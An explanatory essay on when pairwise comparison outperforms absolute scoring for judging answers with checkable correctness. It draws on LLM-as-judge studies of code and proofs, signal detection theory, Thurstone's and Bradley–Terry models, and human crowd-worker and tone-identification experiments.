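# When pairwise comparison beats absolute judgement for tasks with checkable answers

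## What does it mean to compare answers or to judge them one at a time?

In pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two answers to the same question and chooses the better one. In pointwise judgement, also called absolute judgement, the judge takes one answer at a time and either scores it or declares it correct or incorrect. Psychologists have built measurements out of comparisons since the 1920s, and chess tournaments and consumer surveys produce the same sort of data. Both methods are now routine in work on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, because such a model can write many answers to one question and its users need a way to find the good ones. Unlike a poem or a restaurant tip, a computer program, a calculation or a proof is right or wrong whatever the judge thinks, so researchers can check which method finds the right answers more often.

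In one short programming problem, a program must decide whether a string of letters contains a run of exactly k identical letters, with no further copy of that letter just before or after it. For k = 2, the answer is yes for "aab", because of "aa", and no for "aaab". In *V1*, a study of language models that check their own work, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write sixteen programs for this problem. Fourteen were correct, and one of the other two had an off-by-one error. To find the letter that follows a run starting at position i, a program has to read position i + k, but this one read position i + k − 1, which is the last letter of the run. If the rest of its code resembles a correct program, it compares the run "aa" with its own second letter, finds a match and wrongly rejects the run.

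The researchers then made the same model the judge. When it rated the correctness of one program at a time from 1 to 10, it gave fifteen of the sixteen a 10, including the off-by-one program, and gave the other faulty program a 6. The researchers broke the tie by taking the first program in the list, which happened to be the off-by-one program. When the model rated programs two at a time, its ratings over 48 comparisons ranked a correct program first and the two faulty ones last.

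On another problem in the same study, the pointwise method chose the correct program and the comparisons ranked it last. The task was to find the largest number that appears in exactly one window of k consecutive entries in a list, and only one of sixteen programs was correct. All sixteen scored 10, and this time the tie rule happened to pick the correct one. The comparisons favoured a program that counts appearances instead of windows. For the list 5, 5 with k = 2, there is a single window and the answer is 5, but the faulty program counts two fives and returns −1, its code for "none". The pointwise method was unlucky on one problem and lucky on the other, and on both the scores did little to distinguish the programs.

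### The forms a judgement can take

The judge is the person or language model that compares or scores the answers. In a forced choice, the judge must pick A or B. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used forced choice to test 26 language models as judges of code. In each pair, one program passed all its tests and the other failed at least one. A pair with exactly one correct answer is called a mixed pair, and random guessing is right half the time on such pairs. The study also showed each pair twice with the order swapped, because many judges have position bias, which means they favour an answer for its place in the prompt. Judges can also respond to a distractor feature, a property such as length or confident tone that has no bearing on whether the answer is correct.

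Other researchers let the judge decline to pick a winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that could return A, B or a tie, together with its confidence, and *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes comparison scales of three or five points with "about equal" in the middle. Singh and colleagues used side-by-side scores, and so did *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), where the judge reads both answers and then gives each a whole number from 1 to 9. The output looks like two pointwise scores, but it counts as comparison here because the judge saw both answers. One advantage of side-by-side scores is that the gap between them is informative. Singh and colleagues gave a 9 against a 3 six times the weight of a 6 against a 5.

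Pointwise judgement has two main forms: a score on a scale (such as 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100) and a verdict of correct or incorrect. The judge may also have a rubric, which is a written marking scheme setting out what earns or loses credit, or a reference answer. One prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) instructs the judge to check an assistant's answer against a reference before scoring it.

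| Form | Judge sees | Judge returns | When both answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Both answers | A or B | One of them still wins |
| Choice with ties | Both answers | A, B or tie | A tie is possible, but looks the same as for two correct answers |
| Side-by-side scores | Both answers | Two numbers | Both can get low marks |
| Score on a scale | One answer | One number | Each can get a low mark |
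| Verdict | One answer | Correct or incorrect | The judge can reject both |

The measured advantage of comparison depends on how ties are counted. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models score programs from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs with one correct and one wrong program ended in a tie. QwQ-32B gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs, gave the wrong one the higher score in 7%, and tied the rest. Its pointwise success rate is therefore 46% if ties count as failures, and about 69% if they are broken at random. The same model got about 77% in forced choice, so comparison still does better, but breaking ties at random shrinks its lead from 31 points to about 8.

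### What makes an answer checkable

A checkable answer is one whose correctness can be established as a matter of fact by some procedure, such as consulting an answer key, running a test suite or using a proof checker (a program that confirms each step of a formally written proof). The procedure may take a lot of work. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists what makes checking easy enough to train AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, one check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the result closely tracks the quality of the solution. A filled-in sudoku meets all of these conditions well. The sum of two 900-digit numbers is harder to check, since checking it takes about as much work as adding the numbers again. But if someone prepares an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance, each later check is quick.

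Proofs written in ordinary language are harder to check. Expert readers can settle whether one is correct, but they work slowly and make mistakes. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, cite an estimate that the human labels in one large collection are about 90% accurate.

A verifier is a judge or program that decides whether an answer is correct. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. In *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a verifier takes a question, a response and a reference answer, and returns 1 if the response agrees with the reference and 0 if it does not. Even this narrower task takes some understanding, because a verifier that matches text letter by letter will reject "sodium chloride" when the reference answer is "NaCl".

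Most checks in practice give only partial ground truth. They cover only some of what matters, some of the cases, or the training stage.

**The final answer is known but nobody checks the reasoning.** A pupil who reduces 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this example to illustrate a pattern they often found in a small model's work. They also tested leading models of the time on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. Bad reasoning lay behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were selected this way, the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested newer models on hard physics questions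 and found a reasoning error in 24 of 154 solutions with a correct final answer. They counted any false claim, whether or not the conclusion depended on it, so the share of solutions whose argument fails may be a good deal smaller.

**Tests cover only some inputs.** One of the problems in the study by Singh and colleagues asks for a program that matches groups to elements by divisibility. A program that tries every combination would pass a test suite with only small inputs, but it runs out of time on large ones. Tests in real projects miss more, because nobody wrote them with a language model's mistakes in mind. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 212 model-written changes to open-source software, which found that a high pass rate on the project's tests did not guarantee correct code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*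 (2026) found that test suites selected to run as many lines and branches of the code as possible, or to catch as many deliberately planted faults as possible, still detected few of the real faults in model-written programs. This also affects research on judging, because a "correct" program in CodeJudgeBench is one that passed every available test.

**Answer keys are available during training but not in use.** A developer may have a hundred thousand mathematics problems with answer keys, while a user's new question comes with none. The developer can use the keys to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the scores to select answers or train another model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a version called an outcome reward model. It learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, then estimates the chance that a new solution is correct,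 with no answer key to check the estimate.

A single system can have all of these problems at once. If a reward model trained only on final answers fails to detect bad reasoning, it will also fail to detect it on questions that have no answer key.

### From comparisons to scores

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of correctness labels. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which is a close relative of L. L. Thurstone's model of 1927. It gives each answer a hidden quality score, a for answer A and b for answer B, and assumes that only the difference between them affects the outcome:

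P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose a = 2 and b = 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and A wins with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. With equal scores each answer wins half the time, and with a difference of 3 the better one wins about 95% of the time. In practice the scores are unknown, so people collect many comparisons and look for the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

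As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and so do −7 and −8. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it means the scale has no fixed zero or pass mark. From comparisons alone, we can learn that A is probably better than B, and by how much, but not whether A is correct. Separating correct answers from incorrect ones requires outside information, such as a few answers already known to be correct or incorrect. The scores also reflect the judge's preferences. If the judge reliably prefers longer programs, a long wrong program gets a high score, and the formula still fits the data well.

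### Selecting, certifying and training

People judge answers for at least three purposes, and a method that serves one of them well may serve another badly.

One purpose of judging answers is to select the best of several. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N answers to a question and a judge picks one. Pass@1 is the chance that one answer is correct, which is what a random pick would achieve. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of the N is correct, which is what a perfect judge would achieve. The gap between the two is the most a judge can improve on a random pick. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@16 is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 97%, so a good judge can help a lot. Pass@N also depends on how answers are checked. Mang and colleagues found that pass@N for one small model kept rising with N when they checked only final answers, but was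 much lower and seemed to level off near N = 64 when they also required sound reasoning.

Comparison suits selection, which only requires ordering the answers to the same question correctly. But sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and only some are mixed pairs, which contain one correct and one incorrect answer. The run-of-letters problem has fourteen correct programs, which gives 28 mixed pairs. The window problem has one correct program, which gives 15 mixed pairs, and each of the other 105 pairs contains two incorrect programs.

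Another purpose is to certify that a particular answer is correct. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that passes or stops each step of a process as it arrives. There may be no alternative to compare the step with, and being better than an alternative would not make it correct. The judge therefore needs a standard that stays the same across questions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of students' mathematics, similarly treats comparison as central to collecting preferences and pointwise scoring as suited to work that needs calibrated absolute judgements, such as marking by a rubric.

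A judge that is good at selecting may still be bad at certifying. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a 6 and the wrong answer a 5 on one question, then a 9 and an 8 on the next. It selects the correct answer both times, but any pass mark low enough to accept the correct answer with a 6 also accepts the wrong answer with an 8. Now suppose another judge gives every answer to an easy question a 9 and every answer to a hard question a 3. Its scores may track correctness quite well across many questions, because answers to easy questions are more often correct, but they are useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

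The remaining purpose is to produce a training signal, a reward that makes a model more likely to write some kinds of answers and less likely to write others. Mahdavi and colleagues treat verifying single proofs as the natural source of such rewards, and they distinguish it from selecting among several proofs. When every answer to a question fails, correct-or-incorrect verdicts give them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question. A comparison still picks a winner, which may usefully nudge the model towards a nearly correct solution or may reward the most persuasive wrong one. Training also repeats the judgement many times on answers that the judge's earlier rewards have shaped, so an error that would spoil a single selection can become a lasting pattern in the trained model's answers.

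## Why might a comparison be more accurate than two separate scores?

Even with ties in the scores broken at random, QwQ-32B picked the correct program about 8 percentage points more often in forced choice than when it scored each program separately. The gap could mean that the model detected more when it saw both programs together, or only that a five-point scale was too coarse to record what it had detected. To tell these apart, we need to know how accurate forced choice should be if seeing both programs together adds nothing.

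### What signal detection theory predicts

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, describes decisions based on noisy evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone on a foggy street who thinks they hear footsteps and must decide whether a person is coming. The theory represents all the evidence (the sound, a faint outline) as one number, which tends to be higher when someone is there but varies from one occasion to the next.

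The same model fits a judge of answers. Suppose the judge reads an answer and forms an impression, a single number for how correct the answer seems. For wrong answers, these impressions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). For correct answers, they follow N(d′,1), a curve of the same width centred on d′ (pronounced "d prime"). A judge with d′ = 0 can't tell correct answers from wrong ones, and the two curves overlap less as d′ increases.

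Now let the judge declare single answers correct or incorrect, when half of them are correct. The best pass mark is d′/2, where the curves cross. A correct answer passes unless its impression falls more than d′/2 below the average for correct answers, and a wrong one fails unless its impression lands more than d′/2 above the average for wrong ones. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, then

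P(correct verdict) = Φ(d′/2)

In a mixed pair, the judge can simply choose the answer with the higher impression. The difference between two independent impressions has mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The choice is right whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

P(correct choice) = Φ(d′/√2)

For d′ = 1, the verdict is right about 69% of the time and the choice about 76%. For d′ = 2, the figures are 84% and 92%.

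This gap does not show that comparison is more accurate than separate scoring. In this model, the judge forms the same two impressions, with the same noise, whether it sees the answers together or separately. If it records each impression as a score and the scores are compared later, the correct answer gets the higher score 76% of the time. Choosing between the two answers is easier than judging whether a single answer is right because exactly one of the two is known to be right. The judge needs no pass mark, and a convincing wrong answer does no harm as long as the correct one is more convincing. Outside an experiment, there is no guarantee that exactly one answer is right, and both may be wrong.

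Verdicts also depend on how common correct answers are. If only one answer in sixteen is correct, the best pass mark for d′ = 1 rises from 0.5 to about 3.2. The judge then accepts barely 1% of the correct answers but is still right about 94% of the time, because nearly everything it rejects is wrong. The same judge still chooses correctly in 76% of mixed pairs. Comparing verdict accuracy with choice accuracy is therefore a poor way to tell which method is better.

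The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is a fairer summary of a set of separate scores. The curve plots the share of correct answers that pass against the share of wrong answers that pass, for every possible pass mark. A judge who guesses produces a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 under it, and a perfect judge produces an area of 1.

This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. If the pass mark is set at the score of one correct answer, the share of wrong answers below it is the chance that this correct answer beats a random wrong one. That share is also the width of a thin horizontal strip between the curve and the right-hand edge of the plot. Averaging these chances over all the correct answers gives the chance of a correct ranking, and stacking the strips gives the area. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in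 *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, stress that the equality holds whatever the shape of the two score distributions. They describe the area as a reconstruction of random pairs, in which a reader's separate ratings stand in for the choice the reader would have made when viewing both images together.

If we again assume bell curves, yes/no verdicts are enough to predict how accurate a judge should be on pairs without any benefit from comparison. In a worked example of Landy's, an observer says "yes" on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 trials without one, which gives a d′ of about 1.17. A judge of answers with the same results would be right in 72% of single verdicts and should be right in about 80% of mixed pairs. If the judge then chose correctly in 80% of pairs, seeing both answers would have added nothing. Only a clearly higher figure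 would count as a gain from comparison.

### Errors that cancel

The 76% assumes that the errors in the two impressions are independent. Thurstone dropped this assumption in his law of comparative judgement of 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the observation that people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. He infers that the impression each item makes must fluctuate around a typical value, and calls the standard deviation of these fluctuations the item's discriminal dispersion. If the two dispersions are σ₁ and σ₂, and ρ is the correlation between the two fluctuations within one judgement, the difference between the impressions has variance

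σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

Thurstone's *Three Psychophysical Laws* gives the full law: the distance between the two items on the judge's scale equals the square root of this variance times the normal score of the observed proportion of choices (the x for which Φ(x) equals that proportion).

The difference between two impressions is more precise when they are positively correlated than when they are independent. Thurstone's example is a judge in a generous mood who slightly overrates both of two handwriting specimens, so the effect of the mood cancels out in the difference. If σ₁ = σ₂ = 1 and d′ = 1, then with ρ = 0 the variance of the difference is 2 and the choice is right 76% of the time, as before. With ρ = 0.5, the variance is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and accuracy rises to Φ(1), or about 84%.

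Under the same theory, the correlation can also be negative, which can make comparison less accurate than two separate scores. Thurstone noted that a specimen that seems unusually fine tends to make its neighbour look worse to a judge, although he expected this effect to be slight for things as complex as handwriting. With ρ = −0.5 and the average impressions unchanged, the variance of the difference is 3 and accuracy drops to about 72%.

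A shared error favours comparison only if the judge makes it on both answers when seeing them together but not when seeing them apart. A mood can have this effect, but an error that comes from the question usually doesn't. If a judge overrates every answer to questions about geometry, the separate scores of two geometry answers contain the same error, and subtracting one score from the other removes it as well as a comparison would. The part of a score that depends on the question can be large. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, 74% of the variance in a GPT-5 judge's scores lay between prompts and 26% between answers to the same prompt. Much of the variance between prompts may reflect real differences, since the reference scores also varied mostly between prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at 0.27 after subtracting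 each prompt's average.

Comparison does not cancel an error that affects only one answer. If the judge overrates confident prose and only one answer is confident, the whole error remains in the difference between the two answers' perceived quality. Thurstone pointed out that the proportions in his law of comparative judgement are proportions of similar judgements, not correct ones.

### A standard that drifts

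A teacher marking a hundred essays may be stricter at the end than at the beginning. In signal detection terms, the pass mark, or criterion, moves between judgements. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which monkeys' hit and false alarm rates drifted slowly over a session of several hours. In the paper's simulations, all observers had the same true sensitivity to the stimuli, but their estimated sensitivity (d′) was 1.09 with a steady criterion and lower when the criterion fluctuated.

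A shifting standard makes separate scores less accurate than a comparison. Suppose d′ = 1, each impression has variance 1, and the judge's standard varies independently from one scoring to the next, also with variance 1. A score is the impression minus the standard at that moment, so its variance is 2. The difference between two scores then has variance 4 and standard deviation 2, and ranking the answers by score is right with probability Φ(1/2), or 69%. If the judge sees both answers at once, the same standard applies to both and cancels out, so accuracy stays at 76%. The shifting standard also lowers the accuracy of verdicts on single answers, from 69% to about 64%.

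Mathematically, this is another case of a shared error that cancels. In the side-by-side judgement, each impression has variance 2 relative to the standard, and half of that variance is common to both. Thurstone's formula with ρ = 0.5 therefore gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, the original variance. In practice, though, drift has a possible remedy other than comparison. Vloeberghs and colleagues model the criterion as a series in which each value is a fixed multiple of the last plus new noise. If that multiple is 0.9 and the overall drift variance is still 1, two answers scored consecutively are held to nearly the same standard, and sorting their scores is right about 75% of the time. When the answers are scored fifty judgements apart, the figure falls back to 69%. A marker who scores all the answers to one question in a single sitting therefore gets most of the benefit of comparison.

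Differences between judges have the same effect as drift within one judge. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, mention evaluators who tend to give inflated or conservative scores. If a lenient person scores the wrong answer and a strict one scores the correct answer, the wrong answer can score higher even though both people would have preferred the correct one. It is less clear how much a language model drifts if it starts every judgement afresh. It doesn't get tired, but its standard may still vary from one call to the next if its output is sampled at random.

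### Scores that tie

So far the judge could report its impression exactly, but real scales have steps, and two different impressions that fall on the same step produce a tie. The coarsest scale is a verdict of correct or incorrect. With d′ = 1 and the pass mark at 0.5, a judge using this scale passes only the correct answer in 48% of mixed pairs and only the wrong one in just under 10%. In the remaining 43%, it passes both or fails both. If ties are broken at random, the verdicts pick the correct answer in 69% of mixed pairs, while comparing the impressions directly picks it in 76%.

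QwQ-32B's separate scores came close to this pattern, with 46% of pairs in the right order, 7% in the wrong order and the rest tied. Its 77% in forced choice is also close to the 76% that the impressions alone would give. Forced choice could therefore be more accurate almost entirely because it breaks ties, which would be common if the model used the five-point scale as little more than pass or fail. Other combinations of sensitivity and scale could produce similar figures, but we can explain these results without assuming that the model noticed more when it saw both programs.

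A scale with few steps may lose little accuracy if the judge uses all of them. Hanley and McNeil analysed one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans on a five-point scale, from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing each of the 58 normal scans with each of the 51 abnormal ones gives 2,958 pairs, and in about 10% of them both scans have the same rating. If each tie counts as half correct, the ratings rank 89.3% of pairs correctly. A smooth curve fitted to the same data gives an estimate of 91.1% for an infinitely fine scale.

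Language models often do worse, and offering them a finer scale may not help. The GPT-5 judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty values, and it gave two answers of similar quality the same score about two-thirds of the time. On 7,000 pairs, switching to direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. Counting each tie as half an agreement, the judge's agreement with the reference scores rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

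The most informative part of that experiment is the 3,662 pairs in which the separate scores tied although the reference scores differed. Direct comparison agreed with the reference in 78.5% of them, ranging from 66% where the reference gap was small to 94% where it was large. Perhaps the judge could detect many of these differences when scoring the answers separately but lost them in writing down a score, or perhaps it detected them only when the answers were side by side. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Its reference scores also measured the quality of chat answers, which is not a checkable fact, and the advantage of comparison disappeared in a stricter test that used four candidates and counted the text processed. Breaking a tie also doesn't always add information. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that forced choices between answers with nearly equal scores often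 flip when the judge repeats them.

### Differences that show where to look

The gains described so far come from preserving more of what the judge already notices. Seeing both answers may also change what it notices. Someone who reads only the off-by-one program from the run-of-letters problem has no reason to stop at the line with the error. If they also see a similar but correct program, they can see that the two versions of that line conflict. At least one must be wrong, so they know which line to work through by hand.

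A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a correct solution and a wrong one have twenty steps each, the wrong one has an error in a single step, and the judge has time to check five steps of each properly. If it reads each solution alone and picks the steps at random, it finds the error a quarter of the time. If it guesses the rest of the time, it chooses correctly in 62.5% of such pairs. Now suppose the two solutions differ in only four steps. A judge that sees both can check those four and find the error every time, provided its checks are reliable.

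When a comparison leads the judge to check a decisive step that it missed when scoring the answers separately, it raises the judge's d′, the signal-detection measure of how well the judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Adjusting the separate scores afterwards could not achieve this, because they contain no information about a step the judge never checked. Scoring in one sitting can reduce drift, and averaging several scores can break ties, but neither helps the judge find the step to check.

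Comparing two answers can show a judge where to look for an error, but this depends on the answers being similar. If one proof uses induction and the other uses contradiction, they differ almost everywhere, so the differences don't help locate an error. If both answers contain the same mistake, comparing them draws attention away from it. The most visible difference may also be one of length or tone. An experiment could isolate the effect by showing the judge a single answer with the disputed steps marked. If the judge were then as accurate as in a full comparison, the gain would have come from knowing where to look.

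### The argument that scores carry more information

Information theory seems to imply that a choice between two answers can never be better than separate scores. A score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, so it carries up to 6.7 bits of information, while a choice between A and B carries at most one. Comparing the two scores gives the choice, but the choice isn't enough to recover the scores. By the data-processing inequality, a choice computed from the scores alone carries no more information about the true quality of the answers than the scores do.

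The theorem is sound, but it applies only to choices computed from the scores. A judge that looks at both answers and picks one is making a new measurement, with its own errors. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) notes that the argument assumes scores and choices "suffer from the same type of statistical fluctuation". In their experiments with crowd workers, the choices people made directly usually contained fewer errors than the choices computed from other people's scores. Their explanation is that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and then comparing the scores.

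Each of the gains above arises because the assumption fails in some way. A mood or a drifting standard adds noise to separate scores that a direct choice avoids, rounding removes a difference that a direct choice can still use, and comparison shows the judge where to look for errors it would otherwise miss. If a judge has none of these problems and forms two separate impressions that it reports exactly, the argument holds and comparison has no advantage. Scores would then be better because they also show how large the difference is.

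### How noise decides between the methods

A single choice may be less noisy than a score, but it also carries less information, so it isn't obvious which method is more accurate when many judgements are combined. Shah and colleagues worked this out for m items of unknown quality and a fixed number of judgements, n. They compare the methods by minimax risk, the lowest worst-case error that any estimation procedure can achieve. Error here is the average squared distance between an item's estimated and true quality.

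For scores the result is almost immediate. Each item receives n/m scores, the noise in one score has variance σ_c², and averaging divides that variance by the number of scores. For comparisons, suppose that every pair is judged equally often and the noise in one comparison has variance σ². If n is large enough, the two errors are

scores: σ_c² × m/n

comparisons: between b₁ × σ² × m/n and b₂ × σ² × m/n

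The factors b₁ and b₂ depend on σ and on B, a limit on how far the items' qualities can lie from their average, but not on m or n. With ten items and 1,000 scores, for example, m/n is 0.01 and the error of the scores is σ_c²/100. Twice as many judgements would halve the error of both methods, and twice as many items would double it.

The number of items and the number of judgements don't affect which method is better, even though each comparison gives only one bit, because m/n appears in the same place in both formulas and cancels when we compare them. Comparison is better if b₂σ² is smaller than σ_c², and scoring is better if b₁σ² is larger than σ_c². The choice therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is and on the spread of the items.

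The theorem is a much weaker guide to where the boundary lies. In the 2014 paper the factors are 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ = Φ(2B/σ) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ)) and is at most 0.25. Even when κ is 0.25, the factors are 0.0002 and 80. Comparison is then certain to win only if the standard deviation of a score is more than about nine times that of a comparison, and scoring is certain to win only if it is less than about one-seventieth. Almost any realistic case falls in between, and Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary open.

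They also suggest that a comparison is typically less noisy than a single score (σ < σ_c), because direct choices contain fewer errors than choices computed from scores. That evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that σ < √2 × σ_c, because a computed choice contains the noise of two scores, with variance 2σ_c². In Thurstone's terms, beating a computed choice requires only some positive correlation between the errors in judging the two answers, but being less noisy than a single score requires a correlation above one half, unless seeing both answers also raises d′.

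The theorem has two limits when applied to checkable answers. It measures how well a method recovers the quality of every item, while someone selecting an answer only needs the best one. It also sets the average quality of the items to zero, because comparisons alone can't determine that average. If all sixteen answers to a question are wrong, the user needs to know the average, and scores can provide some evidence about it.

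Shah and colleagues recommend measuring how noisy scores and comparisons are before choosing between them, by collecting a few of each on items whose true values are known. This is easier for checkable answers than for most other things people judge. A developer with an answer key can pair correct answers with incorrect ones, have the same judge score and compare each pair, and count how often each method favours the correct answer.

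## What do experiments on people show when the right answer is known?

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on questions with known answers. They ran seven experiments, each with 100 workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They randomly assigned each worker to score items or compare them. The scorers typed a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. The others saw the items in pairs and picked the item in each pair with the larger number.

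Five of the tasks had known answers. Workers judged how much of a box a circle filled, how many words in a paragraph were misspelled, how old someone in a photograph was, how far apart two American cities were, and how high the frequency of a piano note was. The other two tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating how well images matched the search query "Internet", had no right answer.

To compare the methods directly, the researchers turned the scores into choices. If a worker guessed 300 miles for one pair of cities and 500 for the next, they counted that as choosing the second pair. They counted two equal guesses as half an error.

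| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines (no right answer) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
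| Image relevance (no right answer) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

For the last two tasks, "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other. The times are for the whole task, and part of the saving may come from entering fewer answers, since each comparison covers two items.

Comparison had the lower error on every task, by between 2 and 29 percentage points. The gap was widest for distances. People who only had to say which pair of cities was farther apart were right 83% of the time, while the distances people typed ordered the pairs little better than random guessing, which has an error of 50%.

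Differences between strict and lenient people can't explain this, because both numbers in each converted choice came from the same worker. Someone who overestimates every distance by half still puts the distances in the right order. Ties might explain the smaller gaps. A tie adds at most half an error, so the 4-point gap for ages would need ties in at least 8% of pairs, which is believable if people round ages to 30 or 35. The gap for distances would need ties in at least 58% of pairs, which is too many to be believable. It seems more likely that many workers didn't have a good enough sense of how long a mile is. A person can know that Los Angeles is farther from New York than Chicago is without being able to give a sensible estimate of either distance.

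The spelling task is the closest of the five to checking an answer for errors, and both methods did badly on it. Comparing two paragraphs accurately still requires finding the misspelled words. The workers who compared took about a quarter as long as those who counted, so they probably went by a general impression. They still ordered the paragraphs slightly better.

### Recovering the numbers themselves

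In a second analysis, Shah and colleagues asked which method came closer to the true values, rather than just the right order, when several people's judgements were pooled. They could use only three of the tasks. They left out the circle task because the circles differed from worker to worker, and the age task because the pairs of photographs didn't link all ten people, so the comparisons couldn't put their ages on one scale.

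For each of the three tasks, the researchers drew five scorers and five comparers at random, estimated the values from each group, and repeated this 100 times. Estimates from comparisons have no natural unit, so the researchers rescaled all the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1. They measured the average squared error and Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the estimated order is perfect and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order.

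| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

On spelling, the scores had very slightly lower squared error than the comparisons. Shah and colleagues explain that the two kinds of judgement were about equally noisy on this task, with errors of 40% and 46%, so the extra information in a score could make a difference. If three paragraphs contain 2, 3 and 12 mistakes, a reasonably accurate count shows that the third is far worse than the others, while a comparison shows only that it is worse. For distances, the scores were so much noisier than the comparisons that the extra information didn't help.

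The spelling result is effectively a tie. The average squared errors differed by 0.008, while the squared errors varied between random samples of workers with standard deviations of 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for scores. Comparisons recovered the order better on all three tasks, including spelling.

### One tone alone and two tones together

People are good at telling two similar tones apart but surprisingly bad at identifying which tone from a larger set they have just heard on its own. George Miller made this observation famous in 1956, and *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) starts from it. The same thing happens with loudness, line length, the strength of tastes and smells, and the brightness of colours.

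In a typical experiment, the tones are numbered from lowest to highest, and the listener hears one at a time and gives its number. Listeners make no mistakes with two or three tones and rarely make any with four, but mistakes are common with five or more. A listener who made no mistakes would convey 1 bit of information with two tones, 2 bits with four and 3 bits with eight. The amount listeners actually convey stops rising after very few bits, however many tones the experimenter adds.

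Spreading the tones further apart hardly reduces people's errors in identifying them. Stewart and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group heard tones between 420 and 563 Hz and another heard the same number spread from 363 to 652 Hz, and the pattern of errors was almost the same. In another experiment, people could tell stimuli 5 and 6 apart almost perfectly when they were the only two, but confused them much more often when they were part of a larger set. People can evidently hear the difference, so the difficulty is in labelling a single item.

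Stewart and colleagues propose that people don't store a long-term scale. In their model, a listener judges how far the current tone is from the previous one and adds that difference to the number the experimenter gave as the last right answer. Some evidence fits this well. Answers are pulled towards the previous stimulus, so a quiet tone after a loud one seems louder than it is. People are also more accurate when successive tones are close together, which makes the difference easier to judge.

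Other researchers have disputed the model. In 2007 Brown, Marley and Lacouture reported that accuracy also rises after very large jumps, which the model could reproduce only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the rise if its settings are estimated from individual trials, though it underestimates the size of the rise. A later paper, *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, gives more experimental evidence against the idea that people identify tones by comparing each one with the one before. The gap between identifying and discriminating is much better established than any explanation of it.

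If the previous item influences essay markers as it does listeners, an essay's grade depends partly on the essay marked before it. Scores collected one at a time would then already include an uncontrolled comparison.

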